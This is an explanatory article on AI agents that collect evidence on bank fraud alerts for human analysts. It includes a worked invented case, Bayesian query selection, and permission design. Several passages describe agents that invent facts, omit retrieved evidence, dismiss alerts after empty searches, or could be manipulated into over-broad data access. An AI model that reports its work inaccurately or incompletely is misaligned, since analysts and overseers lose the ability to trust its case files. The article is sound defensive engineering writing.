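# AI agents that gather evidence on fraud alerts while human analysts decide

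## Fraud alerts and the analyst's job

Banks, payment firms and online merchants use software to check every transaction for signs of fraud, because there are far too many for people to read. The fraud might involve a stolen card number, a hijacked account, or a customer tricked by a caller into sending money to a criminal. When the software finds something suspicious but not conclusive, it raises an alert. A fraud analyst then works out what happened and decides what to do about the payment. Most of that work is looking things up in one system after another. Since about 2025, firms have started to give these lookups to AI agents, which are language models that can operate other software. The agent collects the facts before the analyst opens the alert, and in more cautious arrangements the analyst still makes the decision.

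### From score to disposition

Suppose a customer orders a $900 laptop late at night, from a new phone, for delivery to an address the shop has never shipped to. Two kinds of software can check the order within a fraction of a second. One is a set of rules, which are fixed conditions written by people, such as "flag a first order above $500 that ships to a new address". The other is a fraud classifier, a statistical model trained on past transactions with known outcomes, which scores how likely each new transaction is to be fraud. A score above a set threshold sends the transaction to an analyst. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for automating card-fraud investigations, says that banks and card networks use rules, a classifier or both.

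Many firms set two thresholds. Software automatically approves transactions that score below the lower one and refuses those above the upper one. Analysts review the transactions in between, which form the review band. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large online merchant whose software approved 82% of transactions and refused 3% on the score alone. A few alerts come from outside the band. That merchant's own rules of thumb sent some transactions to review regardless of score, and Shuster and colleagues note that firms routinely add a random sample. The random sample matters because a firm that investigates only what its classifier flags will never collect examples of the frauds its classifier misses.

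When a bank says that a human makes the final decision on fraud, that is true almost only of payments in the review band. Nobody checks the payments that software approves, including the fraudulent ones, and honest customers whose payments it refuses get a review only if they complain. An agent that helps analysts doesn't change what happens to either group.

The width of the band is a business decision, and it varies a lot between firms. In the *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, a survey by the card network Visa and the Merchant Risk Council, a merchants' trade body, merchants estimated that people screen 21% of their orders on average, down from 25% in 2024. The council's own members estimated 8%.

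Our laptop order falls in the band and joins a queue. The shop can hold the parcel while it waits, but a bank may not be able to delay an instant transfer. An analyst opens the alert, investigates, and approves the order, rejects it or escalates it to a more senior analyst, who may do more research or call the customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe escalation as much more likely to reach the right answer but far more expensive. The recorded outcome of the analyst's choice is called the alert's disposition.

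Firms usually feed the results of investigations back into their detection systems, as new rules or as training data. A careless disposition can therefore harm the customer and, as a wrong label, make the next version of the classifier less accurate.

### Why most alerts are false

Fraud is rare. Customers of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia dispute about 15,000 of the 20 million payments it processes each day, according to iTnews' *CBA continues building out generative AI capabilities*. That is fewer than one in a thousand. Disputes are only a rough measure of fraud, since people also dispute honest mistakes and some victims never notice, but they are enough to show the order of magnitude.

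A hypothetical firm has one million transactions, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It has a good classifier, which catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags only 0.5% of the legitimate transactions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

If every flag becomes an alert, the invented firm's analysts receive 5,795 alerts, of which 800, or 13.8%, are fraud. The other 4,995 are false alarms. The classifier wrongly flags only 0.5% of legitimate transactions, but legitimate transactions are so numerous that these errors far outnumber the frauds it catches. If a share *p* of transactions is fraudulent, and the classifier flags a share *d* of the frauds and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are fraud is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Catching every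 fraud would raise the firm's share only to 16.7%. Halving the false flags would raise it more, but would still leave about three false alarms for every real fraud.

At 20 minutes per alert, the invented queue takes about 1,930 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. About 1,665 of those hours are spent on legitimate transactions. Twenty minutes may be too low. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO's Fraud Case Investigation*, a vendor's case study of First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), reports that its AI tool saves 11 to 13 minutes per case, or 35 to 40%. That implies each case took about half an hour before the tool, and at that rate the queue would take 2,900 hours.

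The share of fraud in the review band varies. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, about 15% of the transactions that analysts reviewed were fraudulent. That is close to the invented firm's 13.8%, but partly by luck, because the merchant's software had already refused the highest-scoring orders and the most obvious frauds never reached the queue. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, found a far lower share in PaySim, a synthetic set of mobile-money transactions, where only 184 of the 103,165 transactions with mid-range scores (0.18%) were fraudulent. Few firms would pay people to review a band like that. The share is probably so low because Sharma chose the cut-offs for research, not to suit a team's capacity. Surveyed merchants decline 18% of the orders they screen by hand and so release about four in five, though a declined order is only a suspected fraud.

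The best recent figure for how much time real teams spend on false alerts comes from a vendor. Nasdaq Verafin's *2026 Global Financial Crime Report* (2026) surveyed 505 professionals at financial institutions, who said that false alerts take up 27% of their teams' hours on average. One in five put the share at 40% or more. These are estimates, the survey covers money-laundering teams as well as fraud teams, and Nasdaq Verafin sells software meant to reduce the time spent on false alerts. Still, 27% is plausible. It is well below the invented firm's 86% because teams do much besides clearing alerts, and because a real fraud usually takes longer to work through than a false alarm.

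Published alert counts don't always reflect analysts' workload. The Commonwealth Bank reports sending 40,355 warning alerts a day (CommBank, 2026), but these go to customers through its app, not to analysts.

A long run of false alarms also tires the analysts who review them. Shuster and colleagues list this alert fatigue among the main difficulties of the job, along with complex investigations and the duty to document every piece of evidence.

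### What an analyst looks up

In Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, the merchant's analysts saw the billing and shipping addresses, the items in the order, the location of the internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. A bank's analyst needs much the same information, plus some that a merchant never sees.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it usually sits |
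|---|---|---|
| Account history | Whether the amount, hour and merchant fit the customer's habits | Core banking or card-processing system |
| Device | Whether this phone or browser has used the account before | Log-in security service, often a vendor's |
| Location | Whether the connection, the shop and the delivery address make sense together | Payment record and a geolocation service |
| Payee | Whether the receiving account is new to the customer or has drawn complaints | Payments system, industry databases |
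| Earlier alerts | What previous analysts found and how they closed the case | Case-management system |
| Customer contact | Whether the customer reported a lost card, or changed a phone number last week | Call-centre and messaging records |

These systems were built for purposes other than helping the fraud team. The core banking system keeps balances correct, and the call-centre software handles calls. Firms bought the systems in different decades from different suppliers, and inherited more through mergers. Privacy rules and internal access limits deliberately keep some of them separate.

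This makes the work slow and uneven. In a case study by Nasdaq Verafin, David Dawson, the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance at FNBO, says that gathering information by hand across systems "can lead to variable starting points for investigators". Two analysts with the same alert may open different screens and so decide from different facts. Dawson's account is plausible, though a vendor's case study will naturally feature the problem that its product solves. If he is right, automated gathering would be useful even if it saved no time, because analysts would start from the same information.

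### Fraud alerts and money-laundering alerts

Banks run a second, outwardly similar alert process for money laundering, which means moving criminal proceeds through accounts to hide where they came from. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes an analyst who receives an automatic alert and must decide whether the activity has an innocent explanation, needs further monitoring, or warrants opening a case that may end in a report to the authorities. Typical triggers include rapid movement of funds and "structuring", which means splitting a large sum of cash into deposits small enough to avoid a reporting threshold.

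Fraud alerts are often more urgent than money-laundering alerts because the analyst is trying to stop money before it leaves, or to catch it soon after. Australian bankers interviewed for Nasdaq Verafin's report describe stolen funds passing within hours through mule accounts, whose holders move money on for criminals. A laundering alert more often concerns a pattern that built up over weeks, and the deadlines for reporting it are also weeks long.

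Fraud also has a victim who is likely to complain. According to Nasdaq Verafin, the bank usually bears the loss when a criminal used the account without the customer's consent, and the customer usually bears it when a scammer tricked them into authorising the payment. Either way, the firm learns from a complaint that it let a fraud through. It learns much less about the honest payments it blocked. In laundering, both sides of the transaction may be content, and a bank often never finds out whether its suspicion was correct. That makes it harder to judge how well a laundering analyst performs, or an AI agent doing part of the analyst's work.

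Fraud and laundering alerts also have different outcomes. A fraud alert ends with someone releasing or blocking a payment, and perhaps refunding a customer. A laundering alert may end in a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a US financial institution files with the authorities. Fraud analysts routinely call the customer, but laundering analysts have to take care that a call does not reveal a report. The two processes overlap, since stolen money needs laundering and US banks also file SARs about fraud. Vendors and surveys often combine them, so it helps to check which kind of alert a figure describes.

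### What an evidence-gathering agent is

An evidence-gathering agent is a language model that receives a fraud alert and chooses which tools to call to collect facts about it. A tool is a predefined software function, such as "return the last 90 days of transactions on this account". The agent uses each result to choose the next tool, and stops when it has enough evidence or reaches a limit. It then gives the analyst a case file containing a summary and the facts it found, each with its source. WorkFusion sells an agent of roughly this type, which writes a narrative report on a fraud alert and routes it to human investigators.

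The fraud classifier applies the same calculation to the same set of inputs for every transaction, and it must finish before the payment goes through, so it cannot read the call-centre notes. The agent handles only the small share of transactions that became alerts, where there is usually more time. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026), a survey of published research, concludes that even for language models acting as classifiers, the results so far favour offline scoring or a selective second stage. None of the survey's 18 fraud sources gave a clean figure for time or cost per decision, so the case for putting a language model directly in the payment path is largely undocumented.

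An agent is harder to justify against an ordinary automation script, which can also query six systems and paste the results into one page, and is cheaper, more predictable and easier to test. The agent is worth using instead only if it adapts, for example by finding that the payee received money from three other customers that morning and pulling those payments as well. Sharma's agent could choose freely among four evidence tools, but in all 60 test cases it called all four in the same order, so a script would have gathered the same evidence. An agent with more tools and messier alerts might do better, but a firm should want evidence of that before paying for one.

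Some agents close alerts themselves. Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced in June that its agents would gain "auto-dispositioning", closing alerts they judge to be false and passing on only those that need a person. Its fraud agent was to start with unusual transfers on ACH, the US network for bank-to-bank payments, and a separate money-laundering agent was to start with structuring. Each institution can choose how much to automate, so the same product can gather evidence at one bank and decide cases at another. Other fraud agents do not handle individual alerts. CommBank (2026) has deployed one that looks for new fraud patterns in payment data and generates detection rules to intercept them.

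Banks that use agents to gather evidence report saving time. FNBO says its agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Nasdaq Verafin's case study of the same bank ties the 50% figure to sanctions alerts and extra checks on high-risk customers, and does not mention fraud. Pindrop's figure of 35 to 40% is a closer match for fraud cases alone. A saving of that size would cut the invented firm's queue from 1,930 hours to around 1,200, and analysts would still have to decide all 5,795 alerts.

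## How an agent assembles a case file

An evidence-gathering agent works in a loop that starts when it reads the alert and lists possible explanations. The language model only produces text, including requests in a fixed format, such as the name of a tool and a customer number. Ordinary software queries the bank's systems and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The loop ends when the model returns a summary instead of a request, or reaches a limit. Palma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*, set the limit at 25 steps for an agent that investigates hijacked advertising accounts at Meta. Shuster and colleagues' card-fraud agent takes about seven steps per case, according to Gabani.

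### One alert, six queries

At 14:20 on a Wednesday, Ana Reyes, an invented customer of an invented bank, sends $4,800 to a payee she has never paid before. Twenty minutes earlier, someone logged in to her account from a phone the bank had not seen before. The fraud classifier puts the probability of fraud at 0.3, which is in the review band, and the bank holds the payment.

That score covers every kind of fraud, so the agent first lists explanations it can test. A thief may have taken over the account, a scammer may have talked Reyes into paying, or she may just have a new phone and a bill to pay. Suppose past alerts of this type suggest probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, respectively.

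| Step | Query | Result | What the agent does next | Takeover / scam / genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | The alert itself | Looks up the 14:00 login | 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.70 |
| 1 | Log-in service: details of the 14:00 session | New phone, correct password, correct code from a text message, mobile network in Reyes's home city | Checks whether the phone number on file is really hers | 0.06 / 0.12 / 0.82 |
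| 2 | Customer profile: contact changes in the last 30 days | Call centre changed the mobile number on Monday | Looks for the call | 0.45 / 0.07 / 0.48 |
| 3 | Call-centre notes: customer number, last 7 days | No records | Searches again by account number, because step 2 shows that a call took place | No change |
| 4 | Call-centre notes: account number, last 7 days | Monday 11:40: caller passed the security questions, reported a lost phone and gave a new number | Checks whether anyone still uses the old phone | No change |
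| 5 | Log-in service: sessions on the old phone since Monday 11:40 | Two sessions, Tuesday 19:12 and Wednesday 08:05, both on Reyes's home broadband | Runs the payee check that the bank requires | 0.93 / 0.01 / 0.06 |
| 6 | Payments system: other payments to the payee, and complaints, last 90 days | No records | Stops and writes the summary | 0.92 / 0.01 / 0.07 |

The agent updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each explanation's probability by how often that explanation would produce the result, then rescales the three to add up to 1. The frequencies are invented. At step 2, for example, a recent change of number precedes 60% of takeovers in which the thief passed the code check, but only 5% of the other cases. Finding such a change raises the probability of takeover from 0.06 to 0.45. The lost-phone story at step 4 changes nothing, because a thief and a real customer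 might both tell it.

Step 1 lowered the payment's total probability of fraud from 0.30 to 0.18. An agent that stopped there would have given the analyst a short file that was accurate but misleading.

In most agents, the model picks a query that looks useful without calculating any of this. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, built a controller for computer-security alerts that does the calculation outside the model. It ranks the available queries by expected information gain per unit of cost. The expected gain from a query is *H*(now) − Σ *P*(result) × *H*(after that result), where *H* is entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the explanations are. After step 1 of the Reyes case, the contact-change query has an expected gain of about 0.09 bits and the payee query about 0.07. Both figures are low because each query will most likely find nothing unusual.

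The frequencies need to come from real cases. Liu and Wang counted them from test runs with known causes, and with those counts a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached a correct and properly supported verdict every time. When they asked models to estimate the frequencies instead, success rates ranged from 7% to 38%. A bank could count its own frequencies from closed alerts, though some of those will have been decided wrongly.

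Choosing queries and knowing when to stop were separate skills. When Qwen2.5-7B chose its own queries, it did worse than random selection. Llama-3.1-8B chose to run another query at all 3,389 decisions, even when one explanation had a probability above 99.9%. Liu and Wang then had the controller end the investigation once an explanation reached 80% and a current observation supported it, and Llama's success rate rose from zero to 92%. Both models are small and old, and Liu and Wang tested them in a simulator they had built. A leading model of late 2026 would probably not fail this badly, but stopping is still hard for such models, as the cryptocurrency cases below show.

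The summary for the Reyes alert might read:

> This is probably an account takeover. On Monday a caller reported the customer's phone lost and changed her number (entry 4), but the phone reported lost has since been used to log in twice from her home (entry 5). The evidence against a takeover is that today's login used the correct password and came from her home city (entry 1). The caller has not been identified. A search on the payee found no records (entry 6), which is weak evidence if the receiving account is new. The suggested next step is to call the customer on the number she had before Monday.

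The last sentence matters, because an analyst who called the number now on file might reach the thief.

### What each entry holds

The analyst needs to be able to check the summary against the entries behind it. Entry 5 could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source system | Log-in security service |
| Query | All sessions on the customer's old phone since Monday 11:40 |
| Time | Query ran Wednesday 14:23; data complete to 14:22 |
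| Status | Records found |
| Raw value | Tuesday 19:12 and Wednesday 08:05, both from the home broadband address |
| Agent's interpretation | The phone is not lost, so Monday's caller was probably not the customer |

The interpretation has its own field because it may be wrong even when the raw value is right. Reyes may have found her phone behind the sofa on Monday night. An analyst who sees the two logins can think of that, but one who reads only "the phone is not lost, so the caller was an impostor" probably won't. Misreadings of this kind are common. Palma and colleagues list four recurring errors by their agent, of which three are misreadings and one is outright invention. In one of the misreadings, the agent concluded that accounts had been hijacked when they belonged to agencies that advertise on behalf of many kinds of business.

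Ordinary software should fill in every field except the interpretation. A model can make mistakes when it retypes an amount or a date, and in a long investigation the original may no longer be in the text it is working from. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tracing stolen cryptocurrency. Software condensed the model's working text once that text reached 200,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word), and a separate log kept every query and result in full.

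*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* gives each item of evidence an identifier, so that the summary can cite it, and a label stating who may see it. The model must also list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence. A checking program then confirms that every cited item exists and that amounts and dates match, and sends the draft back if any check fails. On synthetic money-laundering alerts, only 62% of citations pointed to real items when the model worked without retrieved evidence, compared with 98% for the full system. Only 88% of the full system's sentences cited evidence that contained the facts stated, so analysts still need to read the cited evidence.

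### Why an empty search is not evidence of innocence

Step 3 returned no records because the agent searched by customer number, while this bank's call-centre system files its notes by account number. Step 6 searched correctly, and there were no records to find. If the file described both results as "no concerns found", the analyst could not tell which search had used the wrong number.

How much an empty result should count depends on how likely the search was to find something. If a search returns a record in a share *s* of frauds and a share *f* of genuine payments, an empty result multiplies the odds of fraud by (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*). Mule accounts are often new and victims take time to complain, so suppose the payee search finds a record in 20% of frauds and 1% of genuine payments. If the probability of fraud was 0.30 before the search, an empty result lowers it only to 0.26. If the search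 found a record in 95% of frauds, an empty result would lower it to 0.02. A search that uses the wrong identifier, or fails because a system is down, should leave it at 0.30.

Agents often miss this distinction. In October, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts about possible computer intrusions. Of these alerts, 225 came from a real attack sequence in recorded data, and even the best design dismissed 40.4% of them. One design, a simple loop like the one above, dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search returned records and 98.6% when none did. This gap may partly be because attacks that leave few records are harder to recognise. But harmless alerts showed almost no such gap, and none of the five designs checked whether it had searched enough before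 closing an alert.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA around an evidence ledger, a record that software can add to but never overwrite. Each search produces one of three types of entry: records found, search completed with no records, or search failed. Four components share the ledger:

- The Strategist, a language model, chooses searches and then commits to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with the entries that support it.
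- The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs the searches and writes the entries.
- The Adversary, a second use of the model, sees the thesis and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the thesis, or for specific evidence that is missing.
- The Judge, a third use of the model, weighs the thesis against the challenge. It either gives a verdict or orders another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

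The instructions require stronger grounds for dismissing an alert than for escalating it, because a dismissed alert may never get another look. To dismiss one, the Judge needs either a positive innocent explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing it. AIDA made 4.8 searches on average before a dismissal and 2.3 before an escalation.

In the Reyes case, step 3 would appear in the ledger as an empty search, and the Strategist would have to treat it as a gap. The Adversary would point to the correct password and the home-city network, and might suggest that Reyes had found her phone. In a bank that leaves the decision to people, the analyst would replace the Judge and read both arguments.

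AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and cost about 11 cents per alert. It sent 18.4% of alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly clearing a false alarm, but it never caught an attack that the Strategist had wrongly dismissed, and it never ordered a second round of debate. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone found as many attacks as the full system, with a few more false alarms and less than a fifth of the tokens. The typed ledger and the stricter instructions on dismissing alerts, rather than the debate, therefore probably account for most of AIDA's success in catching attacks, and a bank could copy both at little cost.

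However, some of the instructions were specific to the job, and a bank would have to write its own equivalents. These instructions told the model that, for scanning and reconnaissance, the alert itself may hold the only clue, and scanning made up almost all of the attacks in the main test. But AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks. It missed the other because the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once, found only the original alert, and proposed dismissal. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same thin evidence and agreed.

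### Co-Investigator AI

A money-laundering case that ends in a suspicious activity report (SAR) also needs a written narrative. FinCEN, the US Treasury unit that receives these reports, estimates that the final stages of preparing one take 25 to 315 minutes. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, first tried giving case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models handled simple cases well, but in complicated ones they invented transactions and conversations, even when instructed not to add anything. Correcting the drafts used up the time saved.

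Their alternative splits the work among specialised components:

1. Software turns transactions, account details and risk signals into structured summaries.
2. A privacy guard masks names and other sensitive details before any text goes to an outside language model.
3. A crime-type detector picks out warning signs and uses conventional classifiers to rank the likely crimes, such as elder exploitation or a mule scheme.
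4. A planning agent starts the specialists that the case calls for. They cover transaction fraud, payment volume and speed, country risk, customer messages, location, account health and disputes. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists.
5. A narrative agent writes the draft, after the privacy guard has restored the masked details.
6. A validation agent checks amounts, dates and identities against the source data, and checks that the draft covers what regulators require.

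Three stores of memory support these steps: current regulations, past narratives, and the patterns typical of each crime. Investigators can steer the planning agent, but the main human review comes after the draft is written. An investigator corrects the draft in a secure editor, and a feedback agent passes the corrections into the next version. Naik and colleagues deliberately avoided an "approve-and-go" design, in which the investigator would only sign off.

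This arrangement suits a report that the bank has already decided to write. It would suit an open fraud alert less well, because the reviewer starts from a finished account of why the activity is suspicious, and none of the listed components looks for an innocent explanation, which Reyes's analyst needs.

Six investigators rated the drafts 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 out of 5 for time saved. Naik and colleagues convert these ratings to percentages and conclude that the drafts are 70% complete and save around 61% of investigators' time. The ratings can't support that conclusion, because three out of five for time saved is a lukewarm opinion and doesn't mean that the work took 60% less time.

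### Checklist, free-ranging agent or hybrid

A script that works through a fixed checklist is a simpler alternative to an agent, and some products sold as agents seem to gather much of their evidence this way. NICE Actimize's *A Step-by-Step Look at How Agentic AI Transforms Fraud Investigations* (2026) describes a system that queries identity, transactions, devices, watchlists and earlier alerts simultaneously, before the investigator opens the alert. Simultaneous queries cannot depend on each other's results, so that stage is a checklist, although later stages rank and summarise the results.

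*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) compares three arrangements that Microsoft uses to handle faults in its cloud network. The cost and repeatability figures below are round numbers from the paper, given without supporting measurements, so they are only a rough guide.

| | Fixed checklist | Free-ranging agent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every listed source and nothing else | Any lead, but may skip an obvious source | Every listed source, plus some room to follow leads |
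| Tokens per run | None | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Repeatability | 100% | About 50% | About 90% |

"Hybrid" designs differ in how much freedom they give the model. Malik's version fixes all the steps and uses the model only to interpret, classify or summarise, so it would not have followed the trail to Reyes's old phone. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system that allows more. The system always starts with the same overview query. The model then picks up to four queries from a menu, chooses keywords for a text search and may write one database query of its own. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system can do one more round.

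Eilertsen and colleagues ran each of four models 100 times on identical data. Gemma 3 labeled a set of harmless logs benign 52 times and uncertain 48 times. GPT-5-mini labeled the same logs uncertain all 100 times, a consistent result that doesn't help an analyst.

When an agent investigates the same alert twice, a bank should care whether both runs collect the same facts, and much less whether they use the same words. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) ran two small models 100 times each on two simple tasks. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, produced its most common sequence of steps in only 42% of runs on one task and 56% on the other. But nearly all the variation was in how the model worded its plan, while the tool calls and answers barely changed. When Dhage made the models write their plans in a fixed format, at least 98% of runs matched on every task.

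Token costs shouldn't be the deciding factor for ordinary alerts. At AIDA's 11 cents per alert, the 5,795 alerts of the hypothetical firm described earlier would cost about $630, compared with about 1,930 hours of analysts' time. Token costs could matter more when traces are long. Fu and colleagues' agent used an average of 1.73 million tokens per case, about fifty times as many as AIDA.

For fraud alerts, the best default looks like a hybrid in which software always runs the required queries and the agent then chooses a limited number of follow-ups. Useful follow-ups can become required queries. After a few cases like Reyes's, for example, software can check whether the old phone has logged in since the number changed, without using a language model. Malik's system routinely makes this kind of change after a set number of successful runs and a human review of the final logic. Over eight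 months, the share of its work done by fixed procedures rose from zero to about 45%, and the agent's cost per incident fell by more than 70%. When a procedure breaks, as one did after a firmware update changed the format of some data, the system returns it to the model. Failures are harder to detect in fraud, because a thief who learns about the old-phone check can find a way around it, and the check will keep running without an error while finding nothing.

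### How case files go wrong

Six failures are typical. Some of them leave signs that an analyst can spot from the file alone.

| Failure | In the Reyes case | Can the analyst detect it from the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong customer matched | The call-centre note concerns another Ana Reyes | Usually, if the raw record includes an account number or date of birth |
| Stale data | The device log updates overnight, so this morning's login is missing | Yes, if the entry states how recent the data are |
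| Missed source | The agent never checks for a changed phone number | Only if the file lists the required sources and marks the unchecked ones |
| Invented fact | The summary mentions a complaint about the payee that no entry contains | Yes, by comparing the summary with the raw values |
| One-sided selection | The summary leaves out the correct password and the home-city network | Only if the file keeps every result, including those the summary ignores |
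| Early stopping | The agent stops after step 1, with the probability of fraud at 0.18 | Partly: the file can show where the agent stopped and why, but not what it would have found next |

An analyst can usually check what is in the file, but not always. If a bank's own records have merged two customers, for example, every entry will agree with the others and all of them may be wrong. Data can also go stale while the alert waits in a queue after the agent has finished. Liu and Wang's controller resets its probabilities when the incident changes, keeping the earlier evidence on record but no longer counting it as current. A fraud team could do something similar by rerunning queries for fast-changing data when the analyst opens the alert.

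Omissions are much harder to see, and they can be large. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a few known transfers from each of 24 real cryptocurrency cases and asked it to trace the rest of the stolen money's path. In the PlusToken case, it submitted 903 transfers, all of them correct, but the full path contained 48,074. An analyst who checked each entry would have found no mistakes in a file that covered less than 2% of the case. The other two very large cases had similar results. Most cases were far smaller, and in those the agent usually found nearly all the relevant transfers. A typical fraud alert is smaller still, but one that leads into a network of mule accounts could grow quickly.

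Agents also leave out evidence they have found. On the largest theft, from the exchange Bybit, GPT-6 Astra included about half of the relevant transfers it had retrieved. Three GPT-5.6 models included less than 5% of theirs, though almost everything they submitted was correct. Leaving results out is sometimes right, as in another case where 192 of the 193 relevant transfers the agent dropped had an amount of zero. An analyst can judge these choices only if the agent records in the file what it left out and why.

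Fu and colleagues suggest recording deliberate exclusions, unfinished queries and leads the agent did not follow. Such a list would help in the Reyes file, where none of the six queries checked whether the new phone had also logged in to other customers' accounts. That check could have linked the payment to other victims, but nothing in the six entries would alert an analyst that it was missing.

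## Limiting what the agent can do

Better evidence often requires wider access. Checking whether Reyes's new phone had logged in to other accounts might have exposed more victims, but the agent would have needed access to the records of customers who have nothing to do with her alert. An agent's action scope is everything it is technically able to read, write, send or trigger. If it has a working password for the payments system, payments are in its scope, even if its developers told it never to make a payment.

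Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its task requires. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that people who commented to the US government widely agreed that such principles still apply to AI agents but need adapting. They need more adapting for a fraud agent than for most agents, because it chooses its own queries and reads text written by the people it is investigating.

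### Sorting actions by consequence

How much a mistake matters depends mainly on whom it affects and whether anyone can undo it. If the agent reads a record it doesn't need, it exposes some personal data inside the bank. If it makes a wrong entry in the case file, it may mislead the analyst, who can still check the entry against the source. But nobody can recall a text message sent to a thief, or an instant payment that a money mule has already transferred elsewhere.

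The table applies this ordering to the $4,800 alert. "Needs approval" means the agent can prepare a request, but the request has no effect until the analyst confirms it. "No tool" means the bank has not built a function for the agent to call.

| Action | What could go wrong | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read Reyes's logins, payments, contact changes and call notes for the last 90 days | Staff see more of her data than they need | Allowed |
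| Check whether other customers have paid the payee, complained about it or logged in from the new phone | Unrelated customers' data enters the file | Allowed, but the tools return counts without names |
| Ask an outside service when the new phone number became active | The service learns that the bank is checking this number | Allowed for this one lookup; any other needs approval |
| Add an entry to the case file | The analyst relies on a misreading | Allowed, but the agent cannot edit or delete entries |
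| Recommend a next step | The analyst follows bad advice | Allowed, in the summary only |
| Call or text Reyes | The message reaches the thief | Needs approval; the analyst chooses the number |
| Extend the hold, or hold another of her payments | A genuine bill goes unpaid | Needs approval |
| Release or block the payment, or close the alert | A thief gets the money, or the bank refuses an honest customer | No tool |
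| Read or file a suspicious activity report | The bank reports an innocent customer, or reveals a confidential report | No tool |

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries recommend a similar division, with separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The agent in the table is a reader, except that it also adds entries to the file. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out the agent, since bank records are sensitive. A bank that uses it anyway is relying on narrow access to make up for the sensitivity of the data, and should at least be able to show how narrow that access is.

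A bank with several agents also has to review their permissions together, because those permissions can combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines this problem. Suppose the first agent can read bank records but send nothing, and a second agent can draft and send customer emails but read only the case file. Together they could send bank records to an outsider.

### How software enforces the limits

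*PRISM* (2026), a proposal for reducing what agents can use, reports that mainstream agent software grants permissions once per session and shows the model every available tool. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools the model can see as the agent's standing authority, and would add high-risk tools only when a task needs them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, go further and argue for checking every call, including reads, when the agent makes it. Otherwise, the agent can keep a permission after the reason for it has passed. If an analyst closes the Reyes alert at 14:40, the access the agent received at 14:22 should stop working.

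Step 5 of the investigation, the search for logins on the old phone, could run like this:

1. When the alert opens, the bank's identity system issues a read-only credential for this case. It covers Reyes's account and the permitted tools, and expires when the alert closes or after a few hours.
2. The model outputs the name of the log-in tool, a device and a start time. It never sees the credential.
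3. A gateway, which is ordinary software between the model and the bank's systems, records the request and attaches the credential.
4. The log-in service checks that the credential is still valid and covers this account and this tool.
5. The service inserts the device and start time into a query that the bank's engineers wrote in advance. It takes the account number from the credential, so the model cannot change it.
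6. The service returns at most 200 rows, with a warning if there were more.
7. The gateway logs the result and passes it to the model.

The query in item 5 is parameterised, so the model can fill in a few blanks but cannot alter the rest. Letting the model write its own database queries, as Eilertsen and colleagues' system did once per investigation, is more flexible, but a mistaken or manipulated model could then retrieve anything the credential can reach. Parameterised queries limit the agent to queries that someone anticipated. Engineers can recover some of the lost flexibility by using the log of refused requests to find and add missing tools.

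Limiting the agent's access to one customer's data is hard because a single fraud can involve several customers' accounts. The payee check, for example, has to search every customer's payments. In the arrangement shown in the table, the search runs inside the payments system and the agent receives only a result such as "three other customers, all since Monday". An analyst who needs the names looks them up under her own login.

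The bank also has to decide whose authority the agent uses. If the agent can read bank employees' accounts and the analyst can't, the case file could show the analyst information that the bank's access rules are meant to hide. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues propose tracing every action back to a person who had the right to delegate it. This is difficult for a fraud agent because it usually runs before the bank has assigned an analyst. The bank could tie the agent's authorisation to the case, then filter the finished file according to the access rights of whoever opens it.

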